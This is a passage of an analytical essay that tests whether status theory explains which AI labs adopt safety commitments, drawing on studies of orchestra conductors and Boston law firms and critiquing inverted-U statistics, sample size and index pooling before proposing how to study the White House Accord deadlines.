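The AI industry may fit status theory even though its rankings are much less stable than those in law, where a firm full of Yale and Harvard graduates doesn't lose its standing in seven weeks. The theory is mainly about which firms a customer will consider, and only then about which one it picks. A bank choosing a supplier would probably consider OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whichever of them had the best model that month. The leading group has been the same since at least July 2023, although the order within it keeps changing.

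Leaders in this position can be sure that customers will consider them, but not that customers will choose them. Both the security and the uncertainty could lead them to break safety norms. A lab that customers will consider anyway risks little by weakening a safety practice, and a lab that fears losing customers may want to weaken one that slows down its next model. Anthropic's chief science officer described this fear when he complained of competitors "blazing ahead". A lapse is therefore not good evidence that a leader felt secure, because it may have been responding to competition. The leaders' high scores are harder to explain, because security and competition should both have lowered them.

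### What makes a mid-tier lab fall

Mid-tier labs can fall, as Amazon has since 2023. Outsiders are also close enough that several could overtake a mid-tier lab that misses one generation of models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap is about 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

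Phillips and Zuckerman's condition is narrower than this. Falling has to be "an expected consequence of nonconformity", but Amazon fell because its models were no longer good enough. No AI developer has clearly lost its place because it broke a safety norm, and xAI's late model card did it no lasting harm. According to Begeek, businesses switch between labs because of performance, price and restrictions on data. An executive at a mid-tier lab worried about falling would sensibly spend money on the next model before the safety framework.

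Some mid-tier labs have broken safety norms, and what happened to them should have made the others less afraid of penalties. This makes it less likely that penalties are rare because mid-tier labs conform out of fear.

Most mid-tier AI labs are also more successful in other businesses, and Phillips and Zuckerman warned that a middle-status firm may ignore one audience's expectations if it has had more success with another. Amazon is a leader in cloud services, Microsoft in business software, Meta in advertising and Nvidia in chips. Nvidia's chip customers would hardly care if its language models disappointed everyone. These companies are mid-tier only as model developers, so they have much less reason to be anxious than a mid-tier law firm with one kind of client.

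### Where outsiders can turn

The programmers who build on open models are one alternative audience. They can try a model themselves and may care more about how well it works and what the licence allows than about the developer's safety framework. Prato and colleagues add that an alternative audience frees a firm from the first audience's norms only if the firm isn't near the bottom there as well. DeepSeek has high standing among open developers, so it can neglect Western safety norms. A start-up with a mediocre open model has low standing with both audiences, so it gains little by turning from one to the other.

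Domestic customers are a second audience for Chinese labs. Z.ai, for example, could presumably keep many of its Chinese business customers without publishing a framework in the form agreed at Seoul, though it is unclear how much these businesses ask about severe risks when they choose a supplier. Labs that turn to a home audience still face norms. DeepSeek and Z.ai both signed the Chinese commitments, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. A Western index could therefore classify a Chinese lab as deviant even when it conforms closely to what its own audience expects.

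Defence buyers fit the theory less well, because they deal with leaders as well as outsiders. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for military AI "without ideological constraints" on lawful uses. If military customers reward labs for having fewer restrictions, they could tempt mid-tier labs away from safety norms, which would flatten the peak of the curve. They don't seem to affect every supplier this way. Palantir does much of its business with armed forces, but it signed the White House commitments and met more of the indicators than the average outsider.

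Some outsiders have neither a large protected home market nor a following among open-source programmers to rely on instead. Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, is one of them. The theory predicts that such firms will conform strictly, and Writer came second in the 2025 transparency index. But Cohere sells to similar customers, and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that SaferAI graded.

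Under these conditions, the theory no longer predicts that adoption peaks among mid-tier labs. Leaders can be lax because customers will consider them anyway, mid-tier labs can be lax because nobody punishes them for it, and outsiders should range from very careful to indifferent depending on their customers. Something outside the theory, such as public scrutiny or the founders' beliefs, must then explain the leaders' better record.

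### German and Austrian conductors

The theory may also be incomplete. Prato and colleagues argue that the inverted U appears only among people who start with some security. They distinguish achieved status, which someone earns, from ascribed status, which someone inherits from a group such as a nationality.

The study tested this on the 27 largest US symphony orchestras by budget, from 1918 to 1969. In those years the principal conductor chose what an orchestra played. Of the 100 conductors, the 15 who were German or Austrian counted as having high inherited status because they came from the countries of Bach, Mozart and Beethoven, and audiences thought they had special authority in that music.

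A conductor conformed by playing the composers everyone else played. Prato and colleagues scored each composer by how often other conductors had performed him in the previous five years, relative to the most-performed composer. In their illustration, other conductors play 95 works by Beethoven and five by Moszkowski, so Beethoven scores 1 and Moszkowski about 0.05. A conductor who then plays three works by Beethoven and one by Moszkowski gets the average:

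(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.76

Real seasons averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

For achieved status, the researchers counted a conductor's recordings up to that year and gave more weight to those on prominent labels. They then ranked the active conductors from near 0 to 1. Their model used 1,031 seasons and compared each conductor with himself at other points in his career. It controlled for the orchestra's size, the conductor's experience and his preference for composers from his own country, among other things. If S is a conductor's rank, status changed his conformity by:

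- 0.58S − 0.45S² for Germans and Austrians;
- −0.15S + 0.16S² for everyone else.

The German and Austrian curve is an inverted U that peaks at S = 0.64. The other curve is a U with its lowest point at S = 0.47.

| Change in a conductor's rank | Germans and Austrians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to the turning point | Conformity rises by 0.13 | Conformity falls by 0.02 |
| From the turning point to 0.9 | Conformity falls by 0.03 | Conformity rises by 0.03 |

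The inverted U is lopsided. Obscure German and Austrian conductors were by far the most adventurous, while famous ones were only slightly more adventurous than those of middling fame.

Prato and colleagues explain the two curves by what each conductor had to fear. An obscure German already seemed to belong on the podium, and a bold programme might bring him the reputation people expected of a German. A famous German already had that reputation, so the Germans in the middle had the most reason for caution. An obscure conductor from elsewhere worried about keeping his job and chose conventional programmes. If he became famous, he might return to them, because audiences could start to doubt that he deserved his fame. In the middle, he had neither worry. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the fears from concert programmes and did not measure them directly.

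The evidence for the inverted U is also weaker than the evidence for the U. It comes from 176 seasons, and when Prato and colleagues analysed those seasons alone, the term that makes the line bend was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

The conductor study found no significant curve when it ignored nationality, because the curves for the two nationality groups bent in opposite directions. A flat result for AI labs could likewise hide two opposite patterns. The study also found no significant curve when it compared conductors with one another, only when it followed the same conductor as his status changed. Nearly all the evidence on AI labs is of the first kind, comparing different companies at one time.

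### What a lab might inherit

Prato and colleagues think companies can inherit status from their country of origin, as Scottish whisky makers do. They suggest Gucci would still seem Italian if it were incorporated in the United States. An AI lab could inherit status from its home country or parent company, but neither closely matches a conductor's nationality. A lab's parent can change, as xAI's did when xAI became part of SpaceX. And a Chinese ministry would presumably not rank American labs above Chinese ones just because they are American.

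Google's lab has one of the world's best-known companies as its parent, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn most of their standing themselves. By analogy with the conductors, Google should feel free to deviate, and the other two should be careful in case people question their success. Google did score lowest of the three on its safety framework, on the White House commitments and in the last two editions of the AI Safety Index.

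The analogy fits other companies less well. By this analogy, start-ups with neither a famous parent nor a leading model should be very cautious, but Cohere and Magic wrote two of the three weakest frameworks. IBM should be adventurous because it is a famous old company whose models are behind the frontier, but it is the most transparent developer in the index. A simpler explanation for Google's scores is that it depends less on AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

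Grouping labs by home country gives no better result. If American labs resemble the German conductors, the mid-tier ones should conform more than the leaders, but they don't. Labs from other countries should follow a U-shaped curve, but none of them is a leader, so there is no data for one end of it. Inherited status is a good reason to be wary of averages across all labs, but there isn't enough evidence to say it explains how any of them behave.

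### Divorce cases, injury claims and safety promises

How much a broken safety promise hurts a leading lab depends on the kind of norm it breaks. The best guide is a study of Boston law firms by Phillips and colleagues, who interviewed 18 lawyers, two legal recruiters and 16 corporate clients of elite firms. None of the clients would have punished a firm for handling divorces, but 13 said they would consider leaving one that represented injured people suing companies. When asked about other suits against companies, such as employees' claims, every client objected to at least one kind.

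The researchers looked for more ordinary explanations by asking whether injury work seemed unethical, whether its "no win, no fee" payments were a nuisance, and whether it created direct conflicts of interest. A few people mentioned these problems, but nobody gave one as the main reason. Clients talked about loyalty. They worried that a firm would use what it learned from defending companies to sue them better, or would argue against punitive damages one week and for them the next.

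Phillips and colleagues conclude that elite firms face two kinds of norm. A membership norm is a practice that proper firms usually follow. Breaking it is only indirect evidence that a firm is less able or less committed, and clients give a top firm the benefit of the doubt. A loyalty norm forbids a firm to serve an audience whose interests conflict with those of its existing clients, and high status does not protect a firm that breaks it. Ethical norms, which forbid a firm to serve itself while appearing committed to its audience, are similarly strict.

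For most business customers, a safety commitment is probably a membership norm at best. Boston companies didn't expect loyalty from the specialist trial firms they hired for single cases, and some of those firms sued other companies without losing corporate clients. A business that switches AI labs whenever a better model comes out has a similarly loose relationship with its supplier.

Clients also cared most about lawsuits that threatened companies like their own. One lawyer said that a firm bringing product liability cases would have been a "huge issue" when he worked for a medical device maker, but bothered him less at his current employer, a manufacturer of large equipment. By the same reasoning, a hospital might leave a lab that weakened its protection of patient data, but barely notice if the lab cut back on testing whether its models could help someone make bioweapons. The bioweapons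 risk could be far worse, but it isn't specific to the hospital.

Customers who answer to an audience of their own may be stricter. Executives of listed companies were more likely than executives of private ones to object strongly to injury work, because they had shareholders and newspapers to think about. A large bank might therefore drop an AI supplier after a public scandal even if the bank was in no danger.

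Staff who joined a lab because of its safety promises are a different audience. If the lab drops a promise in order to keep up with its rivals, they may feel that it has served itself while claiming to serve the public, which is close to breaking an ethical norm. If it sells AI to the military without restrictions, those who oppose autonomous weapons may feel that it has changed sides. A leading lab should have no more freedom with this audience than any other, so the theory predicts that conformity rises with status and stays high among the leaders.

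But all three leaders weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Either most of their staff didn't see this as a betrayal, or those who did had too little power to prevent it. Employees who resign give up a salary and probably change little, while a Boston client could take its fees to another firm the same week. Phillips and colleagues also note that high-status firms sometimes escape blame for serious breaches by hiding them or shaping how people interpret them. Labs can do both, since they do much of their safety testing in private and write the announcements of their own policy changes.

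The comparison with Boston has limits. The clients said what they would do in a hypothetical case, and they had paid their lawyers to take their side. Few people who might suffer from an AI disaster have such a relationship with a lab.

### Whether the audiences share one norm

Concert-goers broadly agreed that Beethoven belonged in the repertoire, so Prato and colleagues could measure conformity on a single scale. The audiences for AI safety commitments agree on much less. Investors may welcome a framework that reduces legal risk, but a promise to stop training could cost them a lot of money. Users mostly want a useful, cheap model and may resent safeguards that block harmless requests. Staff disagree, since some joined for the safety work and others for the technology or the pay.

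Governments also want different things, sometimes within one country. US officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release, while the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on use. A lab that tried to please both would have had to be more and less restrictive at the same time.

Publishing a safety framework comes closest to a shared norm. All eight leading and mid-tier companies have published one, though the spread in SaferAI's scores suggests that they agree much less about what a framework should contain. Pausing at a dangerous threshold never became a norm in the same sense. Several companies promised to pause, but it is hard to find a customer who treated the promise as a sign of a serious lab, and the leaders weakened it without losing their position.

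The theory therefore makes different predictions for different commitments. If customers expect a published framework, mid-tier labs should be especially careful to have one, and they were. But the leaders all had one too, whereas the inverted U predicts lower adoption at the top. The theory predicts no link with status when no audience uses a promise to judge which labs are serious, as seems to be the case with pausing.

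Where audiences disagree, each would need its own curve, with different companies in the middle. Regulators might rank Microsoft near the top, while a business comparing models might rank it in the middle. Meta refused the EU Code and then helped write the White House Accord. Counting signatures makes Meta look half-committed, but it may have been conforming quite consistently to what the US government wanted.

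## How the choice of ranking changes the result

Regulators and customers may rank the same AI company differently, so a researcher's choice of ranking partly determines the result. The White House scores, which count public evidence on 30 indicators for 16 companies, are useful for checking how much that choice matters.

### One set of scores in three orders

When the companies are ranked by capability, their scores rise steadily towards the top. The pattern is different when they are ranked by size, which puts the six largest technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) at the top, IBM, Salesforce, Adobe and Palantir in the middle, and six start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at the bottom.

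OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small in 2024, when the scoring ended, but by mid-2026 each was taking in billions of dollars a quarter. Someone using the later revenue figures could reasonably move both to the middle group, with IBM and Salesforce.

| Ranking | Top | Middle | Bottom | Shape | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80.0% | 64.2% | 39.6% | Rises with rank | 75% |
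| Size | 57.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% | Shallow U | 5% |
| Size, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the middle | 57.8% | 58.3% | 39.2% | Barely an inverted U | 19% |

The same 16 scores therefore produce a rising line, a U or an inverted U. The inverted U depends on Apple, which scored 13.3%. Without Apple, the top group would average 66.7% and the line would rise again.

The three rankings aren't equally reliable, though. Dividing the companies into three groups at random would account for 13% of the variation in scores on average. Grouping them by size accounts for less than that, so the U-shaped pattern is probably noise. Capability predicts the scores very well. Amazon's place in the capability ranking is disputable because it was closer to the frontier in 2023, but counting it as a leader leaves the groups in the same order, with average scores of 77%, 63% and 40%.

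The scores also contain some error. Palantir gets zero for protecting model weights in the text of Wang and colleagues' paper, but all three points in their table. This discrepancy changes Palantir's score by ten percentage points and the average for the middle size group by 2.5.

### How to test for an inverted U

Three averages can suggest a curve that isn't there. The usual test includes rank, S, and its square:

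conformity = a + bS + cS².

Many researchers announce an inverted U once c is significantly negative.

A negative c is not enough. Number the capability tiers 1 for outsiders, 2 for the mid-tier and 3 for leaders, and the White House averages give

conformity = 6.4 + 37.6S − 4.35S².

Here c is negative, but the curve peaks at S = −b/2c = 4.3, and no company has an S above 3. So conformity rises all the way up to the leaders, but more slowly near the top.

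*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) explains why an inverted U is not established even when the peak falls within the data, which more careful researchers check. A quadratic fitted to a relationship that rises steeply and then levels off can peak shortly before the end of the data, even though the true relationship never falls. Lind and Mehlum's test therefore requires the slope, b + 2cS, to be significantly positive at the bottom of the range and significantly negative at the top, so the weaker of the two results determines the outcome.

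One example uses data on income and inequality from 29 countries, where economists have long suspected that inequality first rises with income and then falls. The t-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) for b and c are about 2.8 and 2.9, but the t-value for the fall among the richest countries is only 1.85. The inverted U still passes at the usual 5% level, but by much less than the conventional test suggested. For the AI tiers, the estimated slope at the top is +11.5. An inverted U requires a negative slope there, so it fails regardless of the standard error.

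The psychologist Uri Simonsohn thinks this test is also unreliable, because it assumes that the true relationship is quadratic. In the simulations in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), even the stricter version often found U shapes where none existed. The published article, *Two Lines*, reports false-positive rates of up to 100% in some scenarios, such as when the true curve is a logarithm, which never turns down.

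Simonsohn's alternative is to fit two separate straight lines, one to the low-ranked cases and one to the high-ranked. An inverted U requires the first line to rise and the second to fall, each significantly. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its own side. Deciding where to divide the data is the hard part. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. After a reader found a case with a false-positive rate of about 20%, Simonsohn added standard errors that allow for noisier data on one side than on the other.

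In a recent example, a study of 188 employees and their supervisors reported that moderate users of AI were the most creative, based on a significant quadratic term. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data by fitting two lines and found no significant inverted U (p = 0.81). Well over a third of the employees were near the bottom of the scale for AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than a tenth were near the top. The quadratic curve turned down at the top as a side effect of fitting the many employees at the bottom. Without the employees who used AI least, the downturn disappeared.

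Data on AI developers have the same lopsided form, with many outsiders and three leaders. A steep rise in adoption among outsiders could easily make a fitted quadratic curve turn down at the top, whatever the leaders did. Fitting two separate lines would avoid that mistake, but the second line would be based on eight companies at most.

### What 16 companies can reveal

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups, the gap they need is roughly

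3.0 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of companies in the groups. The multiplier combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% target, and it rises to about 3.5 for the smallest comparison below. The White House scores have a standard deviation of 19.5 points.

| Comparison | Gap needed | Gap observed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mid-tier companies against 10 others (hypothetical) | 30 points | – |
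| 4 mid-tier companies against 12 others | 34 points | 14 points |
| 3 leaders against 4 mid-tier companies | 52 points | 16 points |

Even if two more of the 16 companies had been mid-tier, the study would have needed a gap of 30 points to detect a difference. That is more than a third of the distance between OpenAI and Apple, so the study would usually miss a real but modest peak in the middle. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 60 companies in each group, and the industry has fewer than 60 leaders.

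These figures somewhat overstate the gap needed because the standard deviation includes the differences between tiers. Within tiers, scores vary by only about 10 points, which lowers the required gap between leaders and the mid-tier to about 28 points, still well above the observed gap. All three leaders outscored all four mid-tier companies, but small studies that find a difference tend to overestimate its size.

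An inverted U is even harder to establish, because mid-tier labs must show higher adoption than both the leaders and the outsiders. If each comparison has 80% power, the chance that both detect a difference is between 60% and 80%.

### Why more indices don't add companies

Pooling the White House scores with the transparency index, SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks and the latest AI Safety Index does not solve this problem, because the 50 combined scores cover only 27 companies. Eight companies in the top two tiers account for 26 of the scores.

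A second index that scores Anthropic can correct an error in the first, but it provides no evidence about how another company in the same position would behave. The White House scores and SaferAI's grades also largely agree, with a correlation of about 0.85 across the eight companies that appear in both, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

A standard formula converts overlapping scores into an equivalent number of independent ones. If m indices each score n companies, and the correlation between indices is r, the equivalent number is

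nm / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The four indices each score the same eight companies, and their scores have a correlation of 0.85, so the 32 scores carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding the other three indices to the first therefore provides about as much information as adding one more company.

The eight companies may not be eight independent cases, because they influence one another. Wang and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. If its members scored well because they followed the same advice, their six scores partly reflect one joint effort.

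### When the ranking contains the answer

A ranking by reputation would be closer to what status theory describes than a ranking by capability, but a lab's reputation can depend on its safety work. Some people admire Anthropic for this reason. If a researcher surveys AI experts about which labs they respect, and then checks whether respected labs keep their safety commitments, the two measures will be partly correlated because both reflect safety work.

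If capability and safety were unrelated and experts weighed them equally when judging a lab's status, status and safety would still have a correlation of about 0.71, because safety is part of the status judgment. This false upward slope could hide a real inverted U. Ranking labs by revenue creates a milder version of the problem, since some businesses may choose a supplier for its safety record.

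The safety scores can also introduce circularity. Wang and colleagues gave companies points for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are mostly large developers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which has the same flaw. The US AI Safety Institute presumably wanted access to their models because they were among the most capable, so the companies' high rank helped them earn the point.

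The three indicators on sharing with companies, sharing with the government and belonging to a forum that discusses risks have little effect on the result here. Without them, the leaders would still be ahead, averaging 79%, compared with 66% for the mid-tier and 42% for the outsiders.

### The companies nobody scored

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their data leave out xAI, the fifth mid-tier company. Including it couldn't have changed the order of the tiers. A score of zero for xAI would have lowered the mid-tier average to 51%, and a score of 100% would have raised it to 71%. Both are between the outsiders' 40% and the leaders' 80%.

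The gap in the data on outsiders is more serious. The nine with scores had all accepted a White House invitation, and dozens of uninvited developers were never scored. Those developers may well do less. If nine more outsiders had each scored as low as Apple, the outsiders' average would have dropped from 40% to 26%. But that would only steepen the lower half of the line, where both theories predict a rise, so it wouldn't help us choose between them.

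Missing companies could do more to distort a ranking by size. None of China's largest technology companies signed the White House commitments, so the "largest companies" in that ranking are the largest American ones. If the Chinese companies had been included and had scored low, the top group's average would have fallen and the ranking could have produced a clearer inverted U, perhaps more because of nationality than size.

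### What a better study would do

A researcher should choose the ranking before seeing any safety scores, and publish the choice. The choice includes the date for measuring rank, the boundaries between tiers and how to treat awkward cases such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A study can use two or three rankings if it reports all of them.

The plan should also name the statistical test. The creativity study had a public plan, but Simonsohn points out that it didn't say which other variables the analysis would include or how the researchers would interpret the quadratic term. The term was significant with the variables they chose, but not when those variables were left out (p = 0.14). A plan that leaves such choices open lets researchers pick an analysis that produces the curve they expected.

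Each step of adoption needs its own count and its own list of companies:

| Step | Companies to include | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Everyone invited | Full signature, partial signature, refusal or no reply |
| Publishing | Everyone who signed | The date, and a grade from readers who don't know which company wrote the document |
| Following through | Every signatory whose models the promise covers | Kept, broken or impossible to check |

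The invitation list is the hardest item to get because only the organisers have it. A government that wanted to know whether its scheme appealed to small developers could publish the list, or randomly select some of the small developers it invites.

Following companies over time would help more than adding another index. A suitable equation is

conformity = company effect + year effect + bS + cS².

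The company effect absorbs traits that stay the same, such as home country. The year effect absorbs changes that affect everyone, such as a new law. The model can then estimate whether a company became more or less careful as its own rank changed. Rank should come from the year before the safety decision, so that the decision can't affect it.

The three tiers are too coarse to show whether changes in a company's market position predict its commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been in the top tier throughout, so the tiers record no change for them. A continuous measure, such as how far a company's best model trails the best on the market, would show changes within the leading group. Researchers would have to average it over perhaps a year, since the top model changes every few weeks and companies rewrite their safety frameworks much less often. Repeated observations wouldn't make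 up for the shortage of companies, because ten years of data on Amazon still cover only one company.

### What the Accord's deadlines could test

The White House Accord is a chance to do some of this in advance. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that its original text set no penalties or timeline. The companies have since agreed to dates for five promises, which Stan notes are still voluntary. Three are due by 31 December 2026 and two by 31 January 2027.

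All three leaders signed the Accord, as did three mid-tier companies (Meta, Nvidia and xAI). Whichever group conforms more should meet the dates more fully and publish more detail. No outsiders signed, so the Accord can test the inverted U only between mid-tier companies and leaders.

Six companies are too few to test even that half conclusively. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If all three mid-tier companies met a deadline and all three leaders missed it, the probability of a split that extreme in either direction by chance would be 2 in 20, or 10%. A yes-or-no result from these companies can reach the usual 5% threshold only if the researcher committed to one direction beforehand, and even then it takes a perfect split, which has a probability of exactly 5%. Counting all five promises doesn't change this, because the same six companies made them.

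Two of the mid-tier companies, Meta and Nvidia, also helped create the norm. Meta's chief executive drafted the text, and according to Stan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped shape the Accord and gather support. Either would be embarrassed if his company missed the first deadline, for personal reasons that have little to do with its rank. xAI is the only mid-tier signatory without a reported part in the drafting.

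The dates are still worth using, partly because researchers can write down their predictions before the results are in. They would first need to record which teams, auditors and controls each company already had, since a company that renames an existing team hasn't changed much. After each deadline, they could record:

- the auditor's name, what else the company pays it for, and whether it can examine models in internal use;
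- whether the internal team can delay a release, and whom it reports to;
- which systems the technical controls cover, since the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post says they should stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways;
- whether the board committee met, and whether it published anything about its review.

Microsoft and Amazon, the two mid-tier companies that didn't sign, are a useful comparison. If they hire similar auditors over the same months, signing probably made little difference, and pressure from customers or coming laws would explain the hiring better. If Meta, Nvidia and xAI make changes that Microsoft and Amazon don't, signing may have had an effect, though the signers may have been the companies already planning to change.
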